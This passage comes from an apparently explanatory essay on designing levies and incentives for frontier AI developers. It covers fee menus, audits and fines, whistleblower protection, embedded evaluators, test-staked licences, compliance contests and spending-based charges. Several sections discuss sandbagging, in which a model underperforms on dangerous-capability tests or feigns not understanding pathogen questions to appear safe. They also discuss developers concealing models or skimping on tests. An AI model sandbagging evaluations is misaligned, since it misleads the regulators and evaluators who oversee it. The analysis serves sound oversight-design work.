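A regulator that can't see developers' costs can offer a menu of payment options and let each developer choose. Suppose a developer may pay either a flat fee of 200 a year or half of its profit. An able developer with a yearly profit of 500 would choose the flat fee, because it keeps 300 that way and only 250 under the profit share. A weaker one with a profit of 300 would choose the profit share, which leaves it 150 instead of 100. Because the flat fee doesn't rise with profit, the able developer keeps everything it earns from further improvements.

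In their theory of public procurement, Laffont and Tirole recommend a similar pattern, in which efficient firms accept a fixed price and less efficient ones share their costs with the government. To keep developers sorted this way, the regulator can't raise the flat fee above 250, because the able developer would then switch to the profit share. The regulator therefore has to leave that developer with at least 250, which is much more than the developer needs to stay in business. The excess is called information rent.

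In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how a regulator should deal with this rent when it doesn't know a monopolist's costs. Suppose half of the developers are able, and the regulator wants to collect as much as possible. It offers two packages, each combining a capability level with a fee:

| | Package for the weaker developer | Package for the able developer | Able developer keeps | Average fee |
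|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds what they would with no levy | *k* = 6 for 300 | *k* = 10 for 380 | 120 | 340 |
| The weaker developer builds less | *k* = 4.3 for 276 | *k* = 10 for 439 | 61 | 357 |

The able developer can build a model of capability 6 more cheaply than the weaker one can. If it took the weaker developer's package in the top row, it would keep 120, so the regulator has to let it keep as much for building a model of capability 10. Lowering the weaker developer's package to capability 4.3 makes that package less attractive to the able developer, so the regulator can charge the able developer more. A menu can therefore stop able developers from holding back, but a regulator that uses it to raise as much money as possible will make weaker developers build less.

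Menus also require the regulator to commit not to use a developer's choice of package to set next year's terms. The able developer keeps 61 in the bottom row whichever package it chooses, so without that commitment it has good reason to choose the weaker one, and the ratchet effect returns. Menus deal with hidden costs but not hidden capability, so the regulator still has to check that a developer that paid for a 4.3 didn't build a 10.

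### Audits and fines

A fine deters a developer if it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of detection. In the two-year example, a developer gains 20 by holding back, so at a 10% chance of detection the fine has to exceed 200. It gains 100 by concealing a model already in full use, because it earns the full 500 in year one and still pays the lower fee in year two. At the same chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 1,000.

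| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter holding back | Fine needed to deter concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 80 | 400 |
| 50% | 40 | 200 |

These figures assume that the fine is the only penalty. If the developer must also pay the 100 it avoided, a fine above 900 is enough at a 10% chance of detection.

The amounts are in millions of dollars, so a fine of 1,000 is $1 billion, or two years of the able developer's profit. New York's largest fine under the RAISE Act is $3 million. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be $30 million for this developer, whose revenue is $1 billion. Even if detection were certain, a $30 million fine would not deter concealment worth $100 million unless the developer also had to pay what it owed. Legislators set these limits for breaches of safety duties, and a large levy would need much higher limits.

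The fine for holding back is mostly theoretical, because building a weaker model is legal. An inspector would have to prove that the developer could have built a better one and stopped because of the levy. A law against concealment is easier to write, because concealment involves a false statement about something that exists.

Better audits allow smaller fines, but auditors miss things and make mistakes, as they did in the sandbagging experiment by AISI and its partners. If an audit has a 50% chance of finding a concealed model, the regulator has to audit one developer in five to reach a 10% chance of detection. At that rate, if 5% of audits wrongly accuse an honest developer and the fine is 1,000, each honest developer would pay an average of 10 a year in undeserved fines.

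Heavy fines for concealment can also make developers test less. A company can't conceal a result it doesn't have, so the regulator would have to punish careless testing as well.

### People inside the company

Employees often know things that an outside auditor would miss. Suppose 20 people know that a developer has concealed a model, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 33%, which cuts the fine needed to deter concealment from 1,000 to about 300. If legal protection from retaliation raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%.

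The developer can respond by telling fewer people. If only five people know, the chances fall to about 10% and 23%. Keeping the number that low may be hard for a model in full use, since many engineers have to run it. It is much easier to hide that a test was never run, so the law would also need to protect staff who report skimped testing. That protection can lead to false reports and leaked trade secrets.

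A regulator can weaken the incentive to hide dangers by promising not to raise a developer's charge because of a danger it voluntarily discloses. This promise is easiest to keep if the charge depends on something other than test results, such as revenue. Otherwise, the regulator would have to ignore information it needs to calculate the charge.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within the company for long periods. They can see internal models, watch how hard the staff try to elicit dangerous skills, and ask why a planned test never happened. They are therefore one of the few remedies for developers testing less. If they had an 80% chance of noticing a concealed model, a fine of just over 125 would deter concealment. But evaluators need deep access to company secrets, and those who depend on the company's goodwill may become reluctant to criticise it. They also can't stop a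 developer from openly building a weaker model to save money.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give much of this work to private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes and license and audit the private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will lead private regulators to invent better technology for monitoring AI, which they think governments are unlikely to build themselves. Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight.

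Developers who can choose their private regulator may pick the most lenient one. Suppose a regulator can earn an extra $2 million by overlooking a client's bad results, but would lose a licence worth $40 million if the government noticed. To deter this, government audits need more than a 5% chance of catching it. Auditing regulators may be easier than auditing every developer directly, but the government must still be able to recognise bad oversight.

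### Staking a fee on the tests

A regulator can also get unsafe developers to stay out of the market voluntarily. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers pay an entry fee and choose a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much a developer may charge for its service, depending on how its model performs in tests.

In one of the experiments, the fee is 15 and no licence can be worth more than 250. Suppose a licence is worth 250 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If a non-compliant model passes at most 6% of the time, its developer earns no more than 15 on average, which is not enough to profit after the fee. The developer of a compliant model that passes 90% of the time earns 225 on average, or 210 after the fee. The test can therefore be imperfect, as long as non-compliant models don't pass too often. The developer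 bears the burden of proof and loses the fee if it can't show that its model complies.

Singh and colleagues prove that some rules cannot work this way. Suppose a model has to be at least 61% accurate for each of two groups of patients:

1. Model A is 90% accurate for the first group and 40% for the second. Model B is the reverse. Both break the rule.
2. A developer that owns both sends each patient to A or B at random. Its service is 65% accurate for each group, so it passes, although neither model has improved.
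3. A licence that loses money for A and for B also loses money for any random mixture of them, because the expected payment is just an average of the two.
4. The regulator can't design a licence that admits the mixture without admitting A or B. But an honest developer whose single model is 65% accurate for both groups produces the same test results as the mixture, so it has to stay out too.

A set of licences can keep out every non-compliant developer and admit every compliant one only if the non-compliant results form a *credal set*, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any random mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary.

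Each requirement on a checklist may meet the condition on its own, but a rule that rejects models for failing *any* of them usually doesn't. The regulator can either be stricter and also reject all mixtures of non-compliant models, or judge models by their average result across groups instead of their worst. The stricter rule would exclude some good models. In the example, it would reject even a model that was 75% accurate for both groups, because a mixture of two non-compliant models could match it. Using the average would allow a model that served one group badly.

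In the first of three experiments that illustrate the theory, a simulated developer mixed three prohibited patterns of results and got a licence from a regulator that checked only for each pattern separately. The developer did not get a licence when the regulator also prohibited mixtures.

In the second experiment, Singh and colleagues trained two models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using real images in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. The standard model often relied on the background, so it counted as non-compliant and couldn't recover its fee of 15. The other model, which they trained to do well on every group of images, earned a licence worth the full 250. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

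In the third scheme, simulated developers bet on their own models' fairness. The rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups, but developers took part only when their model's gap was about 0.45 or less. The scheme therefore kept out the unfair models and some that barely complied.

The theory assumes that developers act rationally and know how their models will perform. A developer that doesn't know may gamble on entering. Suppose a noncompliant model passes 2% of the time, so entering with one loses 10 on average. A developer that thinks its model has only a 10% chance of being compliant still expects to gain 12 by entering, so the fee gives it only a weak reason to check compliance before entering.

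The scheme also depends on the model behaving in use as it does in the tests. That suits rules that require good performance, such as accuracy for every group, but is much less suited to a levy on dangerous capabilities, because a model that underperforms in the test would look compliant.

### Rewarding more than the minimum

A safety standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. In Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, the regulator adds a contest:

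1. It sets a minimum level of compliance and announces a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, then submits it.
3. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the others at random.
4. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but only the one with the more compliant model gets the premium.

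Economists call this an all-pay auction because every developer spends its money whether or not it wins. Suppose the minimum costs 50 to reach, and developers value the premium at anything from 0 to 40, with every amount equally likely. Under Bornstein and colleagues' formula, a developer that values the premium at *v* spends 50 + *v*²/80. A developer that values it at 20 spends 55, and one that values it at 40 spends 70. Without the contest, both would spend 50.

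Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the contest raises spending on compliance by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. The calculations assume how much developers value release and the premium, rather than measuring this in real companies. The proof also assumes that more compliance always costs more, and that the developer and the regulator test the model on the same kind of data. Bornstein and colleagues checked the first of these assumptions by training image classifiers on data with different shares of a minority group. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4, which fits the assumption for one kind of fairness in one small model.

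Under random pairing, even the developer of the second-best model gets nothing if it is paired with the developer of the best one. Bornstein and colleagues suggest paying each developer according to its rank instead, so that the median developer gets half of the premium.

The contest rewards safety, so it doesn't discourage capability as a levy does. But it measures compliance with a single score, and developers will work on whatever raises that score. If a low result on a test of dangerous skills counts as compliance, the premium gives developers another reason to sandbag. Like the yardstick, the contest also fails if all developers agree to do only the minimum.

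### Charging without measuring capability

The surest way to stop developers from manipulating a capability score is not to base a levy on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI rules should cover companies instead of particular models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They warn that rules triggered by dangerous properties would create "quite perverse incentives" for developers to avoid investigating and disclosing those properties.

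Those who would regulate companies rather than models object to compute thresholds because a government would have to settle many technical questions in law, such as whether computation counts twice when a training run fails and is restarted, or whether a small model is covered if it was trained with little compute using a design that a large model discovered. Companies change more slowly than models, and officials already know how to examine their spending. A rule for companies can also cover risks that don't belong to one model, such as stolen research secrets or two models that are dangerous only in combination.

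Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using research spending to trigger rules, not a levy. Using it to trigger a fixed charge would create another notch. If every company that spent more than $1 billion owed $20 million, one that planned to spend $1.01 billion would have a reason to cut $10 million of research. A 1% charge on spending above $1 billion would avoid this. A company that spent $5 billion would owe $40 million, however capable its models were and whatever its tests showed. But the charge would make research slightly more expensive, including safety research if it counted towards the total.

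A company could also split itself up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators in areas such as banking already treat companies under common control as a single company, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their reply is weaker on the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. If that happens, they think rules for large companies would still be needed but would not be enough.

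Faivre and Cen suggest using a company's own marketing to decide how much tax it owes. If a company advertises an AI product, for example, the tax could apply to all its data centre activity, which avoids arguments over which part is AI. Suppose the tax would cost a company $2 million a year. If the AI label adds $10 million to its profit, the company will keep the label and pay. If the label adds only $1 million, the company will drop it, so the tax at least discourages companies from exaggerating their use of AI.

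The same idea could apply to capability. A developer that tells customers its model is at *k* = 10 would owe the levy for that level, whatever it tells the regulator. This would make it expensive to hide skills that customers want. It would not cover internal models or skills that nobody advertises, such as helping to make a weapon. It would also give developers a reason to save their strongest claims for private meetings.

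Faivre and Cen's benchmark-based exemptions lower the tax for models with good safety scores, which gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, at least on the chosen tests. The regulator would have to keep updating the tests and choose ones that a model can't pass by pretending not to understand a question, because a model that does this when asked about pathogens looks as safe as one that understands and refuses.

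### Which design helps with which response

Some of these designs work well together. For example, a charge on company spending could pay for embedded evaluators, whose findings would not affect the bill. The ratings below are judgements based on the models and examples above, since nobody has tested these designs on AI developers who pay a levy.

| Design | Against building less | Against testing less | Against hiding | Main cost or weakness |
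|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule fixed for several years | Good until the next reset | Weak | Weak for this year's bill | Goes stale when capability moves fast |
| Smooth rate instead of a notch | Prevents large cuts near a threshold | Weak | Makes small lies less valuable | Needs accurate scores for every model it covers |
| Charge based on rivals' results | Good unless developers collude | Good unless they collude | Good unless they collude | Hard on weaker developers |
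| Menu of terms | Good for able developers, bad for weaker ones | None | Reveals costs, not capability | Information rent |
| Audits and fines | Weak, because building less is legal | May make it worse | Good if fines are large enough | False accusations |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Some | Good when many people know | False reports and leaks |
| Embedded evaluators | None | Good | Good | Skilled staff, secrecy and independence |
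| Fee staked on tests | None | Weak if developers can afford to gamble | Weak against sandbagging | Keeps out some compliant developers |
| Contest for the safest model | Avoids penalising capability | Some, for whatever the score covers | Weak | Cost of the premium, and collusion |
| Charge based on company spending | Good, except near the threshold | Good | Good for capability, weak for spending | Misses dangerous models from small developers |
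| Tax based on marketing claims | Weak | None | Good for skills that sell | Misses internal models and unadvertised skills |
| Exemptions based on benchmarks | None | Good for the chosen tests | Weak | Developers may train for the test |
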